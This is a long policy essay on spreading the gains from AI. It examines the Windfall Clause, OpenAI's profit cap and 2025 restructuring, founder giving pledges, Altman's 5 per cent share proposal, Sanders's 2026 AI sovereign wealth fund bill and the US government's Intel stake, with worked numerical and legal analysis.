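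However, a company's controlling owners can take value from the public without seizing its shares. Suppose a company is worth $1,000 and has 1,000 shares, 50 of which belong to the public. If the company sells another 1,000 shares to its founders at 10 cents each, it is worth $1,100, or 55 cents a share. The public still has its 50 shares, but their value has dropped from $50 to $27.50. The founders could also pay no dividends, or move profits out by having the company pay high fees to another business they own. Company law in many countries restricts all three methods, but these rules work only if a court enforces them and somebody has the money and information to sue. A state can also expropriate shares directly. So public ownership still needs an enforcer, though it makes the enforcer's job easier.

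Rights are open to the same objection. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and then had a coup in 1851. In Louisiana, about 130,000 Black citizens could register to vote in 1896. By 1904, after the state adopted a new constitution, fewer than 1,400 were on the rolls. The US Constitution had forbidden racial discrimination in voting since 1870, but the federal government had stopped enforcing the ban.

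In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that institutional solutions alone won't be stable. They rely less on ownership than on spreading technology that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. In the model, this means stopping p from falling, which would work better than any promise if it were possible. But companies will buy the machine that replaces a worker if it is cheaper than the tool that helps her, so the plan needs rules or subsidies, which owners might oppose for the same reasons they oppose transfers.

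### Voters, courts and norms

The model's results are so bleak partly because it leaves out elections. Suppose instead that cutting the transfer creates a 0.3 chance that voters will elect a government that takes 60 from the owners. This raises the expected cost of cutting it by 18, to 23, so a transfer of 20 is stable again even though strikes have lost most of their force. Courts can have the same effect by making the owners pay what they promised, plus legal costs.

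State pensions show that this can work on a very large scale. Rich countries spend on average about 8 per cent of their national income on them, although retired people rarely strike and almost never revolt. Pensioners do vote, and most workers hope to draw a pension one day. A universal payment from AI profits would have both kinds of support. Realists can answer that taxpaying workers have kept those democracies strong, and that the probability of 0.3 may drop once governments no longer depend on workers. This is possible, but the drop would probably take longer than the fall in workers' bargaining power. Drago and Laine concede in *The Intelligence Curse* that cultures, governments and institutions have a lot of inertia.

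Norms have also led powerful people to accept losses. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years. They gave part of the credit to religious reformers whose votes the parties needed in a closely divided Parliament, so religious conviction had some political power behind it. Women's suffrage is another case. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women got the vote mostly because attitudes changed, but they argue that women's suffrage cost the rich little. John Lott and Lawrence Kenny reported in 1999 that American state governments grew after women gained the vote. If suffrage caused that growth, it cost taxpayers money, and norms may have achieved more than Acemoglu and Robinson allow.

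Some realists also deny that force is enough. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a state owes each of its subjects a justification for its power, and that the justification can't be a product of that power. A government that used AI to make people accept their poverty would fail his test, however secure it was.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguishes two kinds of stability. One rests on a balance of forces, which he called a *modus vivendi*. His example is the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each side would have suppressed the other if it had become strong enough. The other rests on conviction. People support the arrangement for moral reasons of their own and would go on supporting it if they became more powerful. The difference would matter greatly under automation. When p falls from 0.4 to 0.1, a transfer that rests on the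 balance of forces falls from 20 to 5, while one that rests on the owners' conviction stays at 20.

Competition can reduce the influence of owners who believe in sharing, though. Suppose six of ten equally rich owners believe in paying, and their capital grows by 8 per cent a year after they have paid, while the capital of the other four grows by 10 per cent. After thirty years the six hold 46 per cent of the owners' wealth instead of 60, even if none of them changes their mind. Values can also change with technology. Drago and Laine cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming made societies more hierarchical and that industry later rewarded freer ones. On his view, a belief in sharing that developed when the economy depended on workers may fade once machines replace them.

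Conviction therefore protects a scheme better when voters, judges and tax officials hold it and use the law against unwilling owners than when the scheme relies on the owners' own conviction. Rawls also didn't expect conviction to survive every distribution of wealth. He thought a welfare state that let a small class own nearly all productive capital would undermine political equality, and he preferred a "property-owning democracy" that spreads capital widely from the start instead of correcting incomes afterwards. So he agreed with the realists that it matters who owns capital before the gains arrive, but he wanted broad ownership to keep citizens equal, while they want it because they expect the owners to stop paying.

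## Promises by AI companies to share future profits

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which AI companies would promise to share extreme profits. It relies on companies signing long before such profits arrive, when they give up little by making the promise. The policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020) that the phrase comes from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As an intern in Oxford in 2018, O'Keefe studied whether American law would let a company sign such a promise. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) then set out the proposal in a report, *The Windfall Clause*.

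### When a company pays, and how much

The clause measures a company's pre-tax profit as a share of world output. A fixed threshold would work poorly because AI might grow the economy so much that today's enormous profits would become ordinary. O'Keefe and colleagues treat a yearly profit above 1 per cent of world output as a windfall. Their illustrative rates work like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

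| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Part of the $5 trillion in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company owes $488.12 billion, a little under 10 per cent of its profit. A company whose profit reached a tenth of world output would owe about 18 per cent of that profit, and no company would owe as much as half.

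In 2020 Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above the first threshold. World output is now about $120 trillion, so payments would start at a yearly profit of about $120 billion, which the largest technology companies have roughly reached. A company with $150 billion in profit would owe $300 million. O'Keefe and colleagues want these small early payments because they would get the company used to paying and make it harder to claim later that it never meant the promise to be binding.

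The clause's thresholds apply to each company separately, which is a serious weakness if several companies share the gains. In today's economy, one company earning $5.4 trillion would owe about $850 billion. Five companies earning $1.08 trillion each would make the same total profit but owe less than $10 billion each, or $48 billion together.

### Who receives the money

The other party to the contract is a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and passes it on or spends it. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three versions. The first is a fund whose expert managers pay for the projects that do the most for human welfare. The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

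If the world has 10 billion people in 2060, the trust could pay each person about $49 from the $488 billion. The expert fund could concentrate the money on the poorest, but its managers would be attractive targets for bribery and political pressure. The report suggests choosing managers from different countries, limiting what any one country can receive, and paying an outside party to monitor the managers and sue them if they misuse the money.

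### Why the promise looks cheap

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate what the promise would cost a company that signed in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of the windfall in their example. They assume the payment of $488 billion would recur every year for ever, and they reduce its value by 10 per cent for each year of delay, since investors value distant money less. If the windfall were certain, the promise would cost $65 billion in present value, and a 1 per cent chance reduces this to $649 million. For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away about $414 million that year. The more usual method of discounting, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives a cost of about $1.1 billion, which is still affordable for a large company.

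The low cost also matters legally. Directors of an American company have to act in its interests, and courts in Delaware, where many large companies register, expect donations to be reasonable. Their guide is the tax rule that lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of their income. A windfall payment could exceed that limit, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. Courts already accept this reasoning for share options. The options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million, brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax when he exercised them in 2012 and 2013. The argument is plausible, though no court has ruled on a windfall clause.

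A company that promises to share future profits would benefit early, through goodwill among customers, easier recruitment of researchers who care about the public good, and a lower risk that a government seizes its assets. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, feared such a seizure in 1946, after it made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. It offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he did not want people to notice how much the company had earned.

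The promise costs more as the windfall approaches. If the company has a 50 per cent chance of the windfall ten years before the first payment, the same method gives a cost of $851 billion, about 1,300 times the cost at signing. Directors who expect a windfall soon have the least reason to sign, so a signature is mild evidence that the company doesn't expect one, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge.

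### A model in which signing pays

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give companies another reason to sign. They start from a 2016 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each company has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the company with the highest c − s wins. A disaster then follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety, and leaves every company with nothing. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much a company minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

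If the companies know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second company and e is the level of enmity between the companies. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 60 per cent, and the expected payoff is 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for its rival.

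A windfall clause makes the winner donate a fraction τ of the prize. Companies value a donated unit at 1 − d, where d measures their dislike of the causes that receive it. Because winner and loser both care somewhat about those causes, the clause narrows the gap between winning and losing, which gives the leader less reason to skimp on safety. In the example, if d is 0.4, a pledge of 71 per cent is just enough to make the leader choose full safety. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.71 and its rival's is 0.57. Both gain, because the pledge removes a 60 per cent chance of losing everything.

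Companies can also gain by signing before they know who is ahead. In the main example of Bova and colleagues, with two companies, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, each company expects a payoff of about 0.58 without a clause. If both pledge the whole windfall, each expects 1 − d, so signing is worthwhile when d is below about 0.4. Signing remains worthwhile at higher values of d when the race is more dangerous because more companies compete or their capabilities are closer together. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, as in the strictest of the conditional contracts discussed earlier.

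In Bova and colleagues' formula, a leader prefers a clause to no clause only if τ is no more than (1 − s)/d, where s is the safety it would choose without one. In the example, a leader with a lead of 0.5 or more would choose full safety anyway, so this limit is zero and any pledge only costs it money. The formula is therefore less reassuring than their conclusion that companies would rarely want to leave once they learned one another's capabilities.

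Suppose the two companies in the main example pledge the whole windfall and d is 0.4. By the formula, the leader then prefers to have the clause only if its lead is below 0.3. If each company's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the lead is that small only 28 per cent of the time. In the other 72 per cent of cases, the leader would prefer to have no clause. The model is therefore a good argument for signing early, but the promise would still need to be enforced. The loser might want to enforce it. It expects 0.6 with the clause and at most 0.5 without it, so it would always want the winner to pay.

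### How control over the money could worsen the race

The model assumes that winner and loser dislike the recipients equally. This would be wrong if the winner's chief executive chose the recipients. A rich executive with strong political views might value control of a very large charitable budget almost as much as personal wealth. Rivals might prefer the profits to go to the winner's ordinary shareholders, especially as many rivals own shares in the winner through pension and index funds.

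Suppose, in the model, that the winner values donated money fully, and that the loser's enmity is 0.5 towards the winner itself but 0.7 towards the winner's causes. If the companies pledge half the windfall, the gap between winning and losing grows from 0.5 to 0.6. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety then falls from 0.4 to 0.33, so the clause makes a disaster more likely.

This objection doesn't apply to a clause that pays an independent fund, and all three proposed distributors would be independent funds. But O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to get their agreement, which would bring back part of the problem. The simplest solution is for every company to name the same recipient before anyone knows which company will win.

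### Can a court make the company pay?

O'Keefe and colleagues address several obvious ways a company might try to avoid paying. It can't hide profits in a subsidiary if the contract counts the whole group's profits, and American law forbids it to pay dividends out of money it owes to others. If it sells the technology to a company that hasn't signed, the sale price counts as profit. This works for a finished product sold at its full price, but less well for unfinished technology, which a company might sell for $80 billion, below the first threshold, to a buyer who later earns trillions.

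Another problem is that investors may prefer companies that haven't signed. The proposed solution is to pay the distributor in shares and let the company sell new shares with a prior claim on profits. This would help the company raise money, but it would also let the controlling owners dilute the public's stake, much as the founders in the earlier example did by selling themselves cheap shares.

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike made a more general objection in 2020, which O'Keefe posted online with his permission in *Jan Leike* (Cullen, 2022). Leike argued that if a company bound by the clause earned $11 trillion in a year, it would be rational for it to spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape that year's payment. The people who write the clause today might have a budget of $10 million, a millionth as much. He could find no evidence that courts can cope with such an imbalance.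 In the "McLibel" case, two activists sued by McDonald's spent about £30,000 on their defence over ten years, while McDonald's reportedly spent several million, still less than a thousand times as much.

Leike's figure of $10 trillion assumes that the clause takes nearly all the profit. Under the illustrative brackets, with world output at $268 trillion, a company that earned $11 trillion would owe about $1.7 trillion. That would still pay for an unprecedented legal campaign. A stronger reply is that a trillion dollars can't buy a much better legal argument than a billion. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out that the recipients would have just as much reason to spend money on the case as the company would.

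Recipients can enforce such a promise only if they can act together. Ten billion people owed $49 each won't go to court, but a single fund owed $488 billion will. O'Keefe therefore wants one recipient, or a few, and a term that makes the company pay the recipient's legal costs. He would also turn the right to payment into a security that investors can buy and sell, as some American states did with the money tobacco companies owed them under a $206 billion settlement. Professional investors would then have their own reason to sue. However, if the fund sold its claim while a windfall looked improbable, it would get a low price, and any later windfall would go to the investors instead of the public.

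The damages would also need to be large enough to deter the company from breaking its promise. Courts usually try to compensate the victim of a broken contract, not to punish the other side. If a company owes $488 billion and faces an 80 per cent chance of having to pay it, refusing saves the company nearly $98 billion on average, before legal costs. Compensation would be harder to win if the company broke its promise before the windfall. English judges award damages for a lost chance, but they ignore chances that they consider "remote speculation". The less likely the windfall seemed at the time, the less the company would therefore have to pay.

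English courts can instead order a company to do what it promised, but they generally won't if money would be an adequate remedy, if the recipient gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would harm an innocent buyer. Good drafting can reduce these risks. The recipient can promise something in return, such as setting up the fund. The company can promise a special class of shares, which money can't easily replace. The two sides can also agree on a panel of experts to value any loss, although the company would have reason to nominate experts who doubt that AI will be very profitable.

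None of these terms would help if the company could defy the court. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the recipient access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit, but they admit that no contract can guarantee the rule of law. Their clause is better protected than an informal pledge, but it still depends on the state being stronger than the company, and realists expect AI to change that.

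### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI has provided the main test so far of a promise to limit profits. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and said that anything above that would go to the nonprofit. As TechCrunch explained, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

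The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules to let the cap on investors' returns rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times within ten years. OpenAI abolished the cap in 2025, and in October that year it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received ordinary shares, which Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued at about $130 billion. It held 26 per cent of the company, according to Tech Economy, and the right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, which Fortune (2025) valued at $135 billion. All shareholders now benefit from any rise in the company's value in proportion to their stakes,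 according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

Whether the nonprofit lost from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors and employees could together have received $1 trillion before reaching their caps, and the nonprofit would have received everything after that. The figure is invented, because OpenAI has not published the total.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
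|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit gained if OpenAI's profits are ordinary but gave up most of its claim if they are extreme, the case OpenAI had designed the cap for. The right to extra shares recovers some of that loss. The Foundation also gets money it can use sooner, and it has made a first commitment of $25 billion to health care and protection against the risks of AI.

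OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns around the time when it might have begun to cost them money. If OpenAI was worth about $3 billion in 2019, as some observers estimate, then a value of $300 billion would have brought its first investors to 100 times their stake, ignoring dilution from new shares. OpenAI also needed new money, and the investors who could supply it did not want a limit on their returns. SoftBank approved $22.5 billion of funding on condition that OpenAI completed the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

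The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, also had leverage, because they supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change. OpenAI had first planned to separate the company completely from the nonprofit, but it dropped that plan in May 2025 after discussions with both offices, according to The Decoder. In October Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, declined to object once OpenAI had accepted several conditions, and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, reached his own agreement with the company. The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' returns, when they decide about safety and security. These conditions protect the nonprofit's control, but they do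 not restore the cap or require the company to pay out any particular share of its profits.

OpenAI's experience is good evidence that a company may revise a promise about distant profits before the profits arrive, even without breaking any law. It is weaker evidence against a windfall clause, because OpenAI's cap had no independent recipient who could insist on it. The nonprofit that would have received the money also controlled the company and needed the company to raise capital. A separate fund with a contract could have refused the exchange or demanded a better price. The case also suggests that an enforcer can change the outcome, since two state officials probably helped the nonprofit keep control. But they could intervene because OpenAI had started as a charity, and most AI companies did not.

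### Pledges by founders

Founders can also promise their own money. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Altman signed the Giving Pledge in 2024. Its signatories, mostly billionaires, promise to donate more than half of their wealth, but the promise isn't legally binding. The Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that fewer than half of the original American signatories who had died had kept their promise.

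Such pledges can be large. If seven founders each owned 2 per cent of a company and gave away 80 per cent of their shares, they would donate 11 per cent of the company's value, about the same fraction as the windfall clause takes from a profit of $5 trillion. The pledge would also raise money even if profits were far below the clause's thresholds. But the founders can change their minds, and they choose the recipients themselves, so the objection about rival executives' causes applies here too. The pledge also doesn't cover the outside investors, who in this example own most of the other 86 per cent.

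Founders can make a pledge harder to abandon by moving shares into an independent charity now, while they are worth less. Google took a step in this direction when it went public in 2004, saying it would contribute about 1 per cent of its equity and profits to a foundation. O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year. Altman's proposal that leading laboratories give 5 per cent of their shares to the US government would likewise transfer ownership rather than rely on a promise to pay later.

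## Public ownership of shares in AI companies

If a company transfers shares to the public now, the public doesn't have to trust it to keep a promise to share its gains once it is rich. Universal basic capital extends this idea by giving everyone in a population a stake. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* contrasts it with universal basic income and with universal basic services, under which the government provides necessities such as food and housing. People could hold their stakes in personal accounts or share the returns of a state-managed fund.

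### The case for owning shares

Altman used to favour cash payments funded by a yearly levy that companies would pay in shares. According to Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, he now prefers "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". In April 2026 his company, OpenAI, proposed a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* that would give every citizen a stake. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the broader economy.

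Supporters like that a public stake grows with capital. Suppose a person receives $1,000 a year. If the payment rises with prices at 2 per cent a year, it reaches about $1,220 after ten years. If it comes from shares whose value and dividends grow by 15 per cent a year, it reaches about $4,050 without a legislature having to vote for the increase.

A stake also works as insurance. A worker might earn $60,000 now but only $40,000 if an AI boom replaced much of her work. With a bond that pays $2,000 either way, she would have $62,000 without the boom and $42,000 with it. With AI shares that pay $2,000 without the boom and $20,000 with it, she would have $62,000 without the boom and $60,000 with it. The insurance fails if AI replaces her but competition keeps AI companies' profits low, because she would then gain from lower prices but not from her shares. A diversified fund like the one OpenAI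 proposes reduces this risk but pays less if a few AI companies make most of the profits.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) provides some theoretical support for public ownership. It models an economy in which machines do all the work. A yearly tax on the ordinary return to capital discourages saving, but a one-off tax on existing capital doesn't, because owners can't go back and save less. The government can then hold capital itself and earn the same return as private owners. In this model, the one-off tax is better than the yearly one, provided investors believe it won't be repeated. But a government that has taken half of a company once could do so again, and investors who expect that will invest less.

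Another weakness of personal accounts is that people can sell what is in them. In the early 1990s Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs cheaply. Roemer's coupons, which citizens can't turn into cash, would prevent this, but they would also stop a family from selling shares to pay for an emergency.

### Altman's 5 per cent and Sanders's 50 per cent

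Sam Altman's plan is for each leading AI laboratory to give the US government 5 per cent of its shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described talks on the plan as very preliminary in 2026. One idea was to put the shares into "Trump accounts" so that American households would own them. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so 5 per cent of its shares was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of 340 million Americans. Paying out 5 per cent of that sum each year would give each person about $6, although other laboratories' shares would add to it.

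Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a tax, which must be paid in shares, on any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robots, or large AI models.

| | Altman's proposal | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives up shares | OpenAI, and other leading laboratories if they agree | Every company above the revenue threshold |
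| Public stake | 5% | 50% |
| Who holds the shares | Undecided, perhaps households through personal accounts | A fund in the Treasury, run by seven commissioners |
| Votes and board seats | Undecided | Half the votes, and as many board seats as they can win |
| Yearly payment | Undecided | Up to 5% of the fund's value, if Congress approves it |

The last entry weakens one of the main arguments for public ownership. The Senate bill only authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on direct payments or on services such as health care and housing. Unless a further law made the payment automatic, Congress would have to approve it every year, so there could still be a fight over it each year. Putting shares in personal accounts would avoid that.

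### What happens to 100 existing shares

Suppose a company is worth $1,000 and has 100 shares, each worth $10. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, Sanders's bill would require it to create 100 new shares for the Treasury, rather than buy 50 existing shares and hand them over. The company would still be worth $1,000 but would have 200 shares, each worth $5, so someone who owned ten shares would have $50 instead of $100. A 5 per cent stake would require only about 5.3 new shares, which would leave each share worth $9.50 and the same person with $95.

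Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* asks whether the share transfer would take from the ordinary people the bill is meant to help, since retirement accounts and public pension funds would also lose. Ordinary people would lose something, but most of them own few shares. If the loss on a $7 trillion transfer fell in proportion to household holdings of listed shares, the poorer half of Americans, who own 1 per cent of them, would lose about $70 billion and gain a claim to half of the fund, worth $3.5 trillion. This calculation leaves out foreign shareholders and traditional pension funds. Pension fund losses might fall on teachers, nurses or the taxpayers who guarantee their pensions.

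The more serious problem arises when the company raises money later. For every share it sells to an investor or gives to an employee, it would have to give the government another one. Suppose the $1,000 company, now half public, wants to raise $100 for a project. The new investor must receive shares worth $100, and the government keeps half of the enlarged company. The earlier private owners gain only if the project adds more than $200 to the company's value, so they would reject a project that costs $100 and is worth $180. With a guaranteed public stake of 5 per cent instead of 50, the project would need to be worth only about $105.

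A company that pays for the project out of its profits or by borrowing doesn't face this obstacle, because the government then bears half of the cost and gets half of the return. The rule would therefore do more harm to young companies that depend on new investors than to established ones with large profits. It also means that the "one-time" tax applies to future investment as well as existing wealth, unlike the levy in Korinek and Lockwood's model. Congress could solve much of the problem by exempting shares that a company sells for cash at their full price, though the public stake would then shrink as the company raised money.

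The revenue threshold has a similar effect. A company with AI revenue of $199 million owes nothing, and one with $201 million owes half of its shares. Owners of a company close to the threshold could gain more by turning customers away than by serving them. A charge that started at a few per cent and rose with revenue would avoid this.

### Where the $1,000 would come from

Sanders's arithmetic is correct, since $350 billion a year shared among 340 million people is about $1,030 each. But his estimate assumes that AI businesses are worth $14 trillion and would keep that value once the government owned half of them. If investors responded by valuing them a fifth lower, the payment would fall to about $820. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would risk no money because it would pay nothing for the shares, but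 households that had come to rely on the payment would still lose part of it.

The source of the fund's cash is less clear. Under the bill, no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's holdings. Axios reads the bill as a ban on selling shares, but this wording arguably lets the commissioners sell by choice. If they don't sell, the money has to come from dividends. Large technology companies typically pay out less than 1 per cent of their value a year. At 1 per cent, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $206 per person.

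The commissioners could use their votes to demand higher dividends, but profits limit what the companies can pay. If the companies are worth 30 times their yearly profits, those profits total about $467 billion. The fund's half would come to about $690 per person even if the companies paid out all their profits. Some of the companies have no profits to pay out. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

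Selling shares would raise the full amount. A fund that sold 5 per cent of its shares each year would have about half of them left after fourteen years, but its value would hold steady if share prices rose by about 5.3 per cent a year. The public would gradually give up its votes in exchange for cash. The fund could also give shares directly to households, or Congress could pay out only the dividends the fund receives.

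The ban on forced sales would do most harm in the future that worries Korinek and Lockwood most, in which AI companies put nearly all of their income into more AI and people consume little of it. Taxes on wages and consumption would then raise little, and they propose harvesting part of the AI capital each year, as one would a growing tree. If people value next year's consumption at 96 per cent of this year's, the simplest version of their model implies a harvest of about 4 per cent a year. With different assumptions about how people value consumption, and with capital that could grow by 20 per cent a year, the harvest is about 11 per cent. A payout of 5 per cent is within that range, but companies that reinvest everything pay no dividends, so a fund that refused to sell shares would become richer every year and have nothing to distribute.

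### Separating the AI business in 90 days

The tax office doesn't need to value a company to collect a tax payable in shares, which is a large administrative advantage. It can take half of the shares whether the company is listed or private. The Treasury would have to value private companies only to calculate the yearly payout, and could use the price at which their shares last changed hands.

Deciding which business the tax applies to is much harder. A company that does both AI and other work would have 90 days to separate them completely, with no shared directors, loans or joint ventures. The American telephone company AT&T had two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in January 1982. Axios compares separating AI from other work to separating online from offline business in 1998. If a search engine answers questions with a language model, for instance, its advertising income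 could count as either AI or non-AI income.

The company would also set the terms on which the two businesses deal with each other. Suppose the search business agrees, before the split, to buy AI services for $10 billion a year when they are worth $30 billion. The AI business loses $20 billion of profit a year, half of which would have belonged to the public. Existing shareholders lose nothing overall, because they own both businesses at the time of the split and keep all of the profit that moves to the search business.

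The bill's penalty may be too weak to deter such arrangements. For a company that underpays, the calculation uses 60 per cent instead of 50. If this means the government ends up with 60 per cent, underpaying costs less on average than complying unless the chance of being caught is above five in six. Shares are hard to hide, so most disputes would probably be about what counts as AI.

### Whether courts would allow it

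The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge Sanders's bill as unconstitutional. It doesn't assess their chances, and no court has ruled on a law like this one.

Their most obvious argument is that the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Courts rarely treat a tax as a taking, which is presumably why the bill calls the transfer an excise tax. But a company would have to pay this tax in voting shares rather than cash, which looks more like taking a particular thing than charging a sum of money. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that making raisin growers give up part of their crop was a taking. The government could reply that no shareholder loses any shares, because the company creates new ones, but that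 may not persuade judges who look at what the old shares are worth afterwards.

Opponents could also argue that the levy is a tax on property. The Constitution requires "direct" taxes, other than income taxes, to fall on each state in proportion to its population. That rule would make a tax on AI companies unworkable. The government's best answer is that it is taxing the activity of running a large AI business. The Court accepted similar reasoning in 1911 when it upheld a tax on corporations. In 2024 it upheld a tax on the undistributed profits of foreign companies but left open whether Congress may tax wealth itself. The government would have difficulty winning that point with a levy that takes half the shares and gives companies no option to pay cash.

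Altman's proposal avoids most of these problems because the companies would consent. Axios expects it would still need an act of Congress. Directors would also have to justify to their other shareholders the decision to give away 5 per cent of the company, though they could use the same arguments as for a windfall clause. A shareholder could reasonably doubt that the gift was voluntary, since the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models while the two were in talks.

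### How the government got its Intel shares

The US government became Intel's largest shareholder in August 2025. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department had awarded the struggling chipmaker nearly $8 billion to build American factories under the 2022 CHIPS Act, and the Defense Department had awarded it about $3 billion. Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says* reports that the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of this money, which had not yet been paid out, into 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company. That is about $20.50 a share.

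In return for the shares, Intel got its money sooner and the Commerce Department released it from most of its obligations under the award, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. The CHIPS Act neither permits nor forbids taking shares, and the Senate had declined to adopt a proposal by Sanders and Elizabeth Warren to require it. Lawfare concludes that the deal probably complied with the letter of the law but not its spirit. Companies rarely sue over deals they have agreed to.

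Intel's shareholders sued, and documents from their case suggest the board had little choice. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes board papers in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also record advice that rejecting the deal would have consequences, and that the board should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration. They are one side's notes, and the minutes of the full meeting are still sealed.

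By April 2026 the government's stake was worth $36 billion, a paper gain of $27 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. Chip shares rose broadly over the same period, so the government's involvement may explain little of the gain. It amounts to about $80 per American, but there is no public wealth fund to distribute it. A policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that a president can't create such a fund by executive order.

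The government has since made many similar deals. The Cato Institute counts 41 companies in which the administration has acquired or sought a stake, though 22 of the deals had only been announced at its latest count. The Intel deal shows that a government can get shares quickly without passing a new law. The government had leverage because Intel was weak and needed money it controlled, and it would have less over a strong company that doesn't need its help.

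### Votes in Congress and public opinion

The general idea of public ownership is popular. In a Verasight survey of 1,690 American adults, 69 per cent said the largest AI companies should transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Support was still 64 per cent when the question named Sanders (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). But this is one poll about an unfamiliar policy, taken before any campaign against it. Support could change considerably if people saw an advertisement about what the plan would do to their retirement savings.

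In June 2026, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

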